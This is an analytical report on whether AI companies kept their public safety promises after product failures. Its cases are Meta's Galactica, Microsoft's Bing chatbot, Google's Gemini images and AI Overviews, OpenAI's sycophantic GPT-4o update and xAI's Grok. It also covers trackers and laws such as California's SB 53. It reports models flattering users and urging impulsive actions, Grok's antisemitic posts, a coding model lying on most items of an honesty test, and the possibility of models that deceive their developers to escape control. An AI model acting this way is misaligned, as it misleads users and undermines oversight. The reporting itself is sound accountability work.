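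Many edits to company pages are trivial. For example, ConductAtlas (2026), a service that compares versions of these pages, logged a change to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card on 7 September. OpenAI had removed a link to an article about the Hugging Face incident and added links to three others, but had not changed the core safety text. Open Terms Archive has been saving 56 policies and terms of use from 12 generative AI services twice a day since November 2025. Such collections mostly omit blog posts and executives' posts, so anyone who wants to check a promise later should save a copy the day it is published.

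Independent tests are the best evidence of whether a measure works and, if repeated, of whether it lasts. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeatedly asks models about more than 400 social issues and records which requests they refuse. It could detect changes in company policy, including unannounced ones. However, many promised improvements are harder to count than refusals.

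Whether a company kept a promise about a test score can also depend on how the test was set up. Forlini reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3, independently scored Astra at 99.9% with a powerful set of supporting tools and 63% with the standard set. Both figures are correct, so an outsider who gets a different score from the company's has not necessarily shown that the company lied.

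Courts and regulators can obtain documents that the public can't. A complaint, such as California's against OpenAI, contains only one side's allegations. Internal emails and sworn testimony are much stronger evidence, but they tend to come out late, and many cases settle before then. Regulators are also slow. The Garante's file on OpenAI contains letters and dates that no reporter could have reconstructed, but its decision came 19 months after its demands. The decision was later annulled on jurisdictional grounds, which doesn't make the recorded dates wrong.

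Former staff can describe how a company made a decision, which almost no other source can. They may also stand to lose a lot of money by speaking. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the industry. Former staff's accounts can be too general to establish that a company broke a particular promise. When 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a warning in 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out how few details they gave. Confidentiality agreements, which the signatories were protesting against, may explain some of that.

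### Who keeps the records

Several groups publicly check whether companies kept their promises, but their scores do not all measure the same thing. The Midas Project (2025) graded the sixteen companies that had promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by 10 February 2025. Its Seoul tracker divides the promise into five components and gives each company a letter grade. No company got better than a B-, but the grade also reflects how good The Midas Project thinks the framework is, so a company could publish everything it had promised and still get a mediocre grade.

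The group's other record, Watchtower, logs changes to safety policies as well as violations of them. Its staff compare a policy's wording with the company's conduct and sometimes ask the company to explain, as they asked Google about Deep Think. Gallagher sorts the cases by whether the company evaded, ignored or changed the rules. Under the six grades, an openly changed rule would be "replaced" or "dropped", and an ignored one might be only "partly kept", but a campaigner counts all three as failures.

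The Midas Project is open about campaigning. It is funded by donations, relies largely on volunteers and says that it publicly presses companies to correct the problems it finds. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics (with Tyler Johnston)*, the group's director discusses borrowing tactics from animal-rights watchdogs. OpenAI has subpoenaed the group. The Decoder reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, linked the company's subpoenas of critics to its legal fight with Elon Musk and possible ties to competitors. This doesn't make Watchtower's findings wrong, and readers can check its quotations. But because the group chooses which cases to investigate, readers can't use its list to calculate how often companies break promises.

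Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch alone, without funding or ties to any organisation. He listed actions he thought AI companies should take and scored the companies on them. He collected their promises on a separate page, which he says in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' commitments* is not connected to the scorecard. A company could therefore lose points for not doing something it had never promised to do.

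ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* has the loosest method. The campaign group pairs "What They Say" with "What They Do", without explaining how it chooses the pairs. In one pair, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicts that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years, while Anthropic lobbies against the enforcement of safety standards in California. That may be hypocritical, but it doesn't show a broken promise, because Amodei was making a prediction. The list is useful for finding old quotations, but the reader then has to look them up in context.

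Academic scoring is more systematic, but it depends on what companies disclose. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, scores companies' public behaviour against a detailed rubric for the eight White House commitments. Companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Some companies may well be careless about security, but a careful one also has reason not to describe its defences, so this score can't distinguish between them.

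The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, tries to fill such gaps with a survey. For its July 2026 report, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Only five companies completed the survey. The institute is also an advocate, though using outside reviewers gives it less control over the grades.

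### What a broken promise can cost in law

No general American law requires a company to keep its public promises, but several punish misleading ones. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The commission considers a claim deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A false report of a completed action easily fits that definition. A broken promise is harder to prove deceptive, because a company can honestly change its plans. The case is strongest if the company never meant to keep the promise or kept advertising it after abandoning it. Statements of values usually carry little legal risk, because courts tend to dismiss them as "puffery", meaning talk too vague for anyone to rely on.

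A first offence typically leads to an order rather than a fine. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 for each violation. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order. States have their own laws, including the California law used in the suit against OpenAI.

Rule 10b-5, a securities rule that protects investors, forbids false or misleading statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling shares. It covers private companies as well as listed ones. Investors who sue under it must show that the company intended to deceive or was reckless. A company that wilfully violates the underlying act can face criminal fines of up to $25 million. A company selling shares to the public for the first time faces a stricter rule, because buyers can sue over an important false statement in its registration document without proving intent. Its forecasts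 also lack the special protection that American law gives those of listed companies. These stricter terms could soon matter for OpenAI, which may go public in 2027, according to Forlini.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, comes closest to making safety promises binding. It requires developers with revenue above $500 million and models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher considers trivial for a company like OpenAI, then valued at $730 billion.

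| Duty under SB 53 | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety report on a new model | On or before release |
| Publish a major change to the framework, with reasons | 30 days |
| Report a critical safety incident to the state | 15 days from discovery |
| Report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

A model card as late as the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model were large enough. The incident rules cover only incidents that involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, and those in which a model deceives its developer to escape control, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so an outsider can't look up whether a company reported an incident on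 time.

The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026, shows that whether a promise was kept can depend on how the framework is worded. OpenAI rated the model "high" for hacking risk, and its framework required special safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Nolan that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though it admitted it had no definitive test for this.

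OpenAI gave this reading in the safety report that accompanied the model, which was late to clarify a rule about what must happen before release. Under SB 53, it could have amended the framework openly and published its reasons. This ease of amendment is also the law's main weakness, since a company can lawfully abandon a promise if it changes the framework first. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

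The EU's AI Act imposes its own duties and does not enforce companies' promises. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The European Commission (2025) treats this duty separately from the one for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring. Under *Article 101* of the act, a general-purpose developer that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026, according to *Who the Commission is actually chasing*, an unsigned guide to the act.

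The European Commission's *Article 73* requires companies to report a serious incident involving a high-risk AI system within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The EU has postponed the rules for most high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Once they apply, a company investigating an incident will have to tell the authorities before it changes the system in any way that could obscure the cause.

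## When a product misbehaves in public, do the promised repairs arrive?

Between November 2022 and April 2025, Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each released an AI product or update that embarrassed the company within days or weeks, and Google did so twice. Each time, the company made some visible change fairly quickly, but the other repairs it promised are harder to trace.

### Meta's Galactica demo, November 2022

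Meta trained Galactica, a language model for scientists, on data that included 48 million scientific papers. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta advertised that the model could summarise academic literature, solve maths problems and write encyclopedia articles. Scientists who tried the public demo soon found that it cited nonexistent papers and credited them to real researchers. Michael Black of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems wrote that its answers were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI For Science Because It’s Broken and Terrible*. The demo also gave no results for queries such as "racism" and "AIDS", probably because of automated filters. Meta took the demo down on 17 November 2022, after three days.

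In a two-sentence statement, Meta thanked people for their feedback, said it had "paused the demo for now" and pointed out that researchers could still use the models. Meta had already paused the demo and made no promises, although "paused" suggests that the demo would come back. It did not mention the invented papers or the filters, or say what it would have to fix first. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, blamed the critics: "It’s no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?"

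Meta never restored the Galactica demo, but the model remained available. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* pointed out that anyone could still use the code, and Papers with Code's *API for the GALACTICA model* still lists five versions with installation instructions. Removing the demo probably protected casual users, but anyone with some technical skill could still generate fake citations.

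A year later Joelle Pineau, Meta's vice president of AI research, told VentureBeat that the company had misjudged people's expectations and would now "manage the release". Meta had already tried to do this in February 2023, when it required researchers to fill in a form to get its next big model, Llama. LeCun gave the reaction to Galactica as the reason. Within about a week someone leaked the model on the message board 4chan. Meta did make an organisational change that it had not promised in November, but the restriction had little effect after the leak.

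No company knew how to stop its models from inventing facts. ChatGPT came out two weeks after Galactica and had the same problem, which OpenAI admitted in its announcement. Pineau maintained that Galactica had invented less than other models.

### Microsoft's Bing chatbot, February 2023

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in early February 2023 and let a limited group of people try it. Some of them got replies that sounded angry or hurt. In one exchange that Prakash (2023) describes, the chatbot replied that it felt "betrayed and angry" after a user turned out to be a journalist.

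Microsoft's first long response, *The new Bing & Edge*, reviewed the first seven days of testing and reads mostly like product news. Microsoft reported that 71% of ratings for the AI-powered answers were a thumbs-up. Further down, it conceded that in conversations of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into "a style we didn't intend". Readers who had not seen the news would not have known what that style was.

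Most of the remedies Microsoft proposed were tentative, and it gave no dates for any of them. It said it "may need to add" a way to restart a conversation, and it was "considering" a control for how creative the answers should be. It was firmer about a plan to give the model four times as much source material for factual questions, such as those about financial reports.

Two days later, Microsoft announced in another *The new Bing & Edge* post that it was limiting each conversation to five turns, where a turn is one question and one reply. It had not promised this limit. Users complained, and Microsoft began to loosen it within days.

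| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| By 31 March | 20 | 200 |

The third row shows a kept promise. In *The new Bing and Edge*, the post that announced the limit of 60 daily turns, Microsoft said it planned to raise the limit to 100 "soon" and stop counting ordinary searches towards it. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) reported both changes three days later. Microsoft also introduced a choice of tone, from "Precise" to "Creative", and a counter that showed users how many turns they had left. Users wanted all of these changes, and none required Microsoft to show that it had fixed the model.

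The last row is more troubling. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) put the limit at 20 turns by the end of March, above the 15 questions at which Microsoft had said the trouble began. The model may have improved by then. When the limit rose to 10, Microsoft executive Yusuf Mehdi referred to "steady progress with quality of experience" in a post quoted by Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023). But he gave no figures, and outsiders could not see whether the model was now getting four times as much source material.

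A similar fault appeared later. In February 2024 Microsoft investigated reports of disturbing replies from Copilot, the new name for Bing's chatbot. It said users had deliberately written prompts to get around its safeguards, an explanation similar to its statement a year earlier that users had provoked the model.

### Google's pictures of people, February 2024

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating pictures of people at the start of February 2024, and three weeks later the pictures went viral. People who asked for historical scenes got figures of implausible ethnicities, and Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* reported that Gemini often played down or ignored white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people on 22 February.

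The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, gave a clearer explanation than Meta or Microsoft had (*Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, 2024). He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, so that a request for football players would not produce only one ethnicity, but had failed to allow for requests where a range was obviously wrong. He added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

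Raghavan promised that Google would improve the feature "significantly" before turning it back on, and that the work would include "extensive testing". He gave no date, didn't define a significant improvement and didn't say who would do the testing. He explicitly declined to promise that Gemini would stop producing offensive results, and promised instead to "take action whenever we identify an issue". That promise applies only when Google decides that something is an issue.

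At a conference in Barcelona on 26 February, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he hoped Gemini's ability to generate images of people would be back in a few weeks. Six months later, on 28 August, Google announced that the feature would return over the following days, using a new image model called Imagen 3. At first it would be available only to paying subscribers writing in English.

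Hassabis had only expressed a hope, so strictly speaking there is no promise to grade. If we treat it as a promise for "the coming weeks" and allow three months, Google was about three months late. I would not hold the delay against Google, because Raghavan's promise mattered more.

If Google had kept to a few weeks, it might have had to turn the feature back on before it was ready. The new model and the long delay suggest Google took the repair seriously. No comparable outcry followed the feature's return, though outsiders still cannot tell what the extensive testing involved.

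### Google's AI Overviews, May 2024

By Google's own account, extensive testing had not been enough for its next troubled product, AI Overviews. These are summaries that a language model writes at the top of Google's search results. Google began showing them to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024, and within days people were sharing absurd ones. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes one that recommended eating a rock a day and another that listed glue as a pizza ingredient. Google first said it was taking "swift action".

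At the end of May, Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, published a fuller account, *AI Overviews*. She wrote that hardly anyone had asked how many rocks to eat, so the system had found one of the few pages on the subject, which was satire. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum. Reid also wrote that many of the worst screenshots were fake.

The post consists almost entirely of completed actions. Google had made "more than a dozen technical improvements", and Reid described a few of them:

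- better detection of nonsensical questions, and less use of satire
- less use of posts by ordinary users where they could give misleading advice
- fewer summaries for the kinds of question where they had not proved helpful
- "additional triggering refinements" for health, meaning changes to when a summary appears

In the post, Reid promised only to "keep improving", without saying which health topics the refinements covered or giving an error rate. Reid reported that Google had found a content policy violation on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced a summary. That figure counts summaries that were harmful or obscene by Google's definition, so it leaves out those that were wrong but neither harmful nor obscene.

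Outsiders cannot say how much the dozen improvements helped because they never had a reliable measure from before the repairs. They can check the post's descriptions of how the product works, and several no longer match its behavior. For example, Google said it aimed not to show summaries for hard news. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a republished New York Times article, describes a Toronto data analyst who asked Google in late 2025 when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. A summary saying there were no credible reports of his death appeared directly above a news story about it.

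Reid had also written that Google built the summaries to show only information backed up by top web results. For the same article, a startup called Oumi tested this on 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but the share of correct answers whose links did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%. By these figures, the share of all answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%.

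Google objected that the test used questions built by OpenAI, that some of its reference answers were wrong, and that it did not reflect what people search for. The last point is fair, and Oumi also used AI to mark the answers, which introduces more errors. These problems affect the accuracy figures more than the comparison between the two dates, since Oumi used the same test both times.

In a later analysis, *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, Petrova (2026) reports that one in nine claims lacked support from the sources. This looks milder than Oumi's finding but may be much the same, because Petrova counts single claims while Oumi counted whole answers. If an answer makes seven claims and each has a one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the answer will contain at least one unsupported claim about 56% of the time.

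Repairs matter most for health questions. In January 2026 The Guardian found that the summaries gave misleading normal ranges for liver blood tests. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) explains that they left out factors such as age, sex and ethnicity, so a patient could misread a result. Google removed the summaries for two of the questions, and Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed that they were gone. However, slightly reworded questions could still produce a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* (2026). In 2024 Reid had written that Google doesn't "simply 'fix' queries one by one". From the outside, the removals looked very much like one-by-one fixes, though Google may also have been working on a broader one.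 It told reporters it does not comment on individual removals.

The problem has also appeared in France, where Google introduced the summaries in July 2026. Mendès France (2026), in *On fait tous confiance aux aperçus IA de Google*, describes 24 summaries about books on Lyme disease. All 24 recommended, without a warning, a book by Christian Perronne, a doctor who lost a senior hospital post in 2020 over remarks that the hospital authority called unworthy. This is one commentator's test of one topic, so it is weak evidence of how common such answers are.

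Nobody outside Google can say how common they are. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Outsiders can't check the one-in-7-million figure for the same reason.

### OpenAI's flattering update, April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later admitted that the update had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

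OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. OpenAI blamed too much attention to "short-term feedback" and listed several remedies, such as better training techniques and more honesty "guardrails", without giving dates for them. Willison (2025) found this post "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second one, from 2 May, and compared it to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

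The second post, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), does explain the fault in unusual detail. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For this update, OpenAI had added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People tend to reward agreement, so the new signal pushed the model towards flattery. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

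OpenAI then had three chances to catch the problem before release. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small group of users and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI sided with the users and launched, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

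OpenAI wrote that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so the company had some warning. In November 2025 The New York Times reported, from interviews with current and former staff, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had objected to the update, and that people who got the update in the A/B test had been more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. OpenAI's post lists "usage patterns" among the things such tests measure but does not describe the patterns it found. If the newspaper is right, the post left out a commercial reason to launch the update.

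### What became of each promise

The table covers the main promises in both posts. None had a date, so each gets a year.

| Promise | Later evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Let users choose from several default personalities | Four personalities in August 2025 | Kept on time |
| Let users steer ChatGPT with real-time feedback | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
| Add sycophancy tests to the checks before a launch | Results published with GPT-5 in August 2025 | Kept on time |
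| Block a launch over behaviour such as deception or personality, even if users like the model | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Add an opt-in "alpha" test in some cases | Nothing conclusive | Unknown |
| Give more weight to hands-on testers | Nothing that outsiders can see | Unknown |
| Improve automated tests and A/B tests generally | New tests for sycophancy and distress, but little about A/B tests | Partly kept |
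| Test more widely whether models follow OpenAI's published principles | The same new tests | Partly kept |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Announcements of at least two updates | Partly kept |

The personalities were the easiest promise to check. Çıtak (2025), in *GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy*, reported that they arrived with OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5. They may not reduce flattery much, though, because users who enjoy it have no reason to choose a blunter personality.

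The sycophancy tests are the best evidence that OpenAI changed its internal process. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), dated 30 July, compared OpenAI's statements with its actions. Eight days later, OpenAI released GPT-5 and the *GPT-5 System Card*, which included sycophancy figures quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch. On a fixed set of messages designed to elicit flattery, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's fast version scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

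These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed and scored the tests. The percentages also lack a starting point, as did the 82% reduction OpenAI advertised in 2023. The commentator's deeper objection is that training a model to avoid obvious flattery may teach it to flatter people in ways they don't notice. A test for obvious flattery would then show an improvement while the danger grew. The commentator still considers the reduction a real short-term gain.

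OpenAI was slower to test for related dangers. In May it admitted that its research on emotional reliance, where people come to depend on the chatbot, was not yet part of its launch checks. When it released GPT-5 in August, it said it was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on 27 October, reported that the company had consulted more than 170 mental health experts and updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, cutting the share of unsatisfactory responses in conversations involving emotional distress by 65–80%. By then OpenAI faced a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and the family had cited the GPT-5 system card to argue that the company's earlier testing was badly inadequate.

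The addendum also counts towards the promise to explain updates between major launches. So does OpenAI's mid-August announcement that it had made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. OpenAI had failed to announce the same kind of subtle change in April. But it published no figures with the August announcement, and the promise covers every update, so two good examples are not enough for a higher grade.

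### GPT-4o comes back

When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed the older models from ChatGPT on the same day. Surge AI, a company that evaluates models, describes the backlash from people who found GPT-4o more personable and its successor "stiff and robotic". Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI brought back was not the one from April 2025, so the company did not undo its rollback. But it restored a model that was, by its own measure, nearly three times as sycophantic as the new default, because customers missed it. OpenAI had decent reasons to do this, since some people had come to rely on GPT-4o and taking it away overnight could have harmed them too. Still, the company had written in May that pleasing users was not a sufficient reason to release a model.

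Sycophancy persists in newer models and is still hard to measure from outside. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) compares ChatGPT-5.3 with models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. One of its tests uses disputes from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers gave the model each side's version separately and checked whether it took the side of whoever was asking. They ran each test in the ordinary app and through the API, the connection programmers use, and got different results. Outside researchers often test through the API because it is quicker, so their results may not show whether a company kept a promise about its app.

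### Visible repairs and internal ones

Most of the fast repairs removed something: a demo, long conversations, pictures of people, an update. A company can do this before it understands the fault, and any user can confirm it. But users also notice what they have lost. Microsoft began to loosen its limits within four days, and OpenAI brought back GPT-4o within a week, both after complaints.

Changes to internal process attract no such complaints, but outsiders cannot verify several of them, including Google's extensive testing of Gemini's pictures, the extra source material for Bing, and the greater weight OpenAI promised to give its expert testers. OpenAI's promise to block launches is the hardest to check, because outsiders cannot distinguish a model the company held back from one it never built.

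It is also the promise most relevant to what went wrong in April 2025. A sycophancy test would have helped, but OpenAI had already overruled a warning from its own testers, and it could overrule a test result too. OpenAI could make the promise easier to check. Before testing a model, it could publish the sycophancy score that would stop a launch, and each year it could report how many launches it had delayed over behaviour.

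## What happened after each of xAI's promises about Grok?

Elon Musk's company xAI makes the chatbot Grok. People can talk to Grok privately, in its own app or on Musk's social network X, or tag the @Grok account in a public thread for a reply everyone can see. xAI had to explain Grok's behaviour in February, May and July 2025 and in January 2026, so outsiders can use each incident to test the promises that came before it.

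| Made in | Promise | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Publish a safety framework by February 2025 | Kept late |
| May 2025 | Publish "every prompt change" | Partly kept |
| May 2025 | Stop employees changing the prompt without a review | Unknown |
| May 2025 | Have a team monitor Grok's answers round the clock | Unknown |
| August 2025 | Release no model that lies more than half the time on a set test | Partly kept |
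| January 2026 | "Urgently" fix the safeguards on images | Partly kept |
| January 2026 | Punish anyone who makes illegal content with Grok | Partly kept |
| June 2026 | Give Canada's privacy regulator progress reports and outside audits | Unknown |

### Two unauthorised changes

In February 2025, users who read Grok's system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, told users that an employee had added it without asking anyone. According to Fortune (2025), he also said the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI’s culture yet". xAI removed the line after people complained, and Futurism's *Get Grokked* confirmed the removal.

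Babuschkin made no promise, but eWeek reports that he admitted code reviewers had missed the change. So xAI had a review process, and one employee's idea of how to handle Musk's critics still reached the public.

On 14 May Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the @Grok account. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, whoever made the change this time had got around the review. xAI did not name the person, and heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* pointed out that it did not explain how someone without permission had such access.

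The explanation may well be true, since people do ignore procedures, but it excuses xAI less than it seems to. On Coombs's scale, the public hardly blames a company for tampering by an outsider, but xAI attributed this to an employee. And if the explanation is true, xAI had three months' warning from the February incident. It announced no new controls until much the same thing had happened again.

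In its May statement, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and to let the public comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok", as IT-Online quotes it. It also promised to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without a review, and to set up a 24-hour team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

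The first of these promises is unusually easy to check, and xAI initially kept it. By 19 May it had put the prompts on GitHub, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). But xAI did not say whether the 14 May change was the reason Grok cast doubt the next day on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust.

### May's promises in July

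On 8 July, days after Musk advertised an update to Grok, the @Grok account posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI first responded that it was removing the posts and had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025).

xAI published a longer apology late on Friday 11 July. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that xAI blamed an update that had introduced "deprecated code", meaning old code that should no longer have been in use. The code made Grok prone to echo what users were posting on X, including extremist views, and was active for 16 hours. xAI said that the underlying model was not at fault, and that it had removed the code and "refactored the entire system", as quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI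 apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Programmers normally use "refactor" for reorganising code without changing what it does, so it is an odd word for a repair. xAI described both repairs as complete, but outsiders could not check either of them.

xAI's own account of the fault is the best evidence that it had not kept its promise about publishing prompts. Among the text it blamed was an instruction telling Grok that "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noted that this line did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. Less than eight weeks after the promise, then, Grok had been running on an instruction that the public could not see. xAI was updating the GitHub page by hand, so somebody may simply have forgotten. But users had caught the February instruction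 by reading it, and in July they never had the chance.

xAI did better the following week. Users had found that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before giving its own. By 15 July xAI had changed the prompt and published the edits, which Willison (2025) linked to. One new line told Grok not to base its answers on the "stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI also said it meant to correct the habit in the model itself, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, but it publishes too little about its training for anyone to check that.

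xAI later seems to have stopped publishing Grok's prompts. In late May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on a site that tracks software projects, listed the last change as six months old. That period includes the whole scandal over sexualised images. It is hard to believe that nobody at xAI edited a prompt for half a year, though the company may have responded to the scandal by changing filters instead.

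The promised review is harder to judge. If a reviewer looked at the July update, that person either approved the instruction about political correctness or missed it. If nobody reviewed it, xAI had left a gap in the new checks. A more innocent possibility is that the checks covered only deliberate edits to the prompt, and the old text came back by accident through a change elsewhere in the code. xAI never described the checks, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened.

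The fault lasted 16 hours, which is a long time for something anyone on X could see. The monitoring team may not have existed yet, or it may have noticed quickly but lacked the authority to switch Grok off. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Three people working separate 40-hour shifts each week can cover at most 120 of its 168 hours. xAI could have used other staff for monitoring, so the grade is "unknown" rather than something worse.

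### A limit on lying

xAI's Seoul promise fell due in February 2025. It published a draft framework that month, but Gallagher describes it as largely placeholders. A fuller version came in August, six months late.

The August framework included a numerical limit that could block a release, which is rare in such documents. xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict what it otherwise treats as true. The promise is precise, though 50% is a lenient limit.

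One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers, which had scored 71.9%. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. This is partly reasonable, since people rarely ask a coding tool about its beliefs. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models often do. A coding model that falsely reports that its program works can also do a lot of ordinary damage. Since xAI applied its limit to some models and not to others, the fairest grade is "partly kept".

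xAI's next relevant release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate", but the score is under the limit only if it measures lying. A score this close to the limit deserves some suspicion even if nobody cheated, because on a test with 1,000 questions, chance alone could move the result by about three percentage points in either direction. A second run might have put the same model over the limit. A company could make its limit more meaningful by requiring a margin or letting an outsider run the test.

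When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, breaking its own framework carried no legal penalty. A similar release could now lead to a fine under California's SB 53, if xAI is big enough for the law to apply.

### The image restrictions of January 2026

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI introduced a button that let X users edit any picture on the platform with Grok, including pictures of strangers. Users soon began asking Grok to undress women and children. The fullest record of what X and xAI did next is the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), which examines whether they broke Canadian privacy law. Its dates for the fixes come from the companies.

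| Date | What the companies did |
|---|---|
| 28 December | Started X's crisis procedure and began searching for illegal images |
| 8 January | Blocked sexualised images of real people from the @Grok account, and limited its image tools to paying users |
| 14 January | Applied the same block to Grok's app and to private chats on X |

Their public statements were vaguer. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that by 3 January the Grok account had posted, "We've identified lapses in safeguards and are urgently fixing them". The account posts the chatbot's automatic replies, but xAI also used it for the July apology, so readers can't tell from the account name whether a person at the company has promised anything. Reporters who quote the post should ask xAI to confirm the promise.

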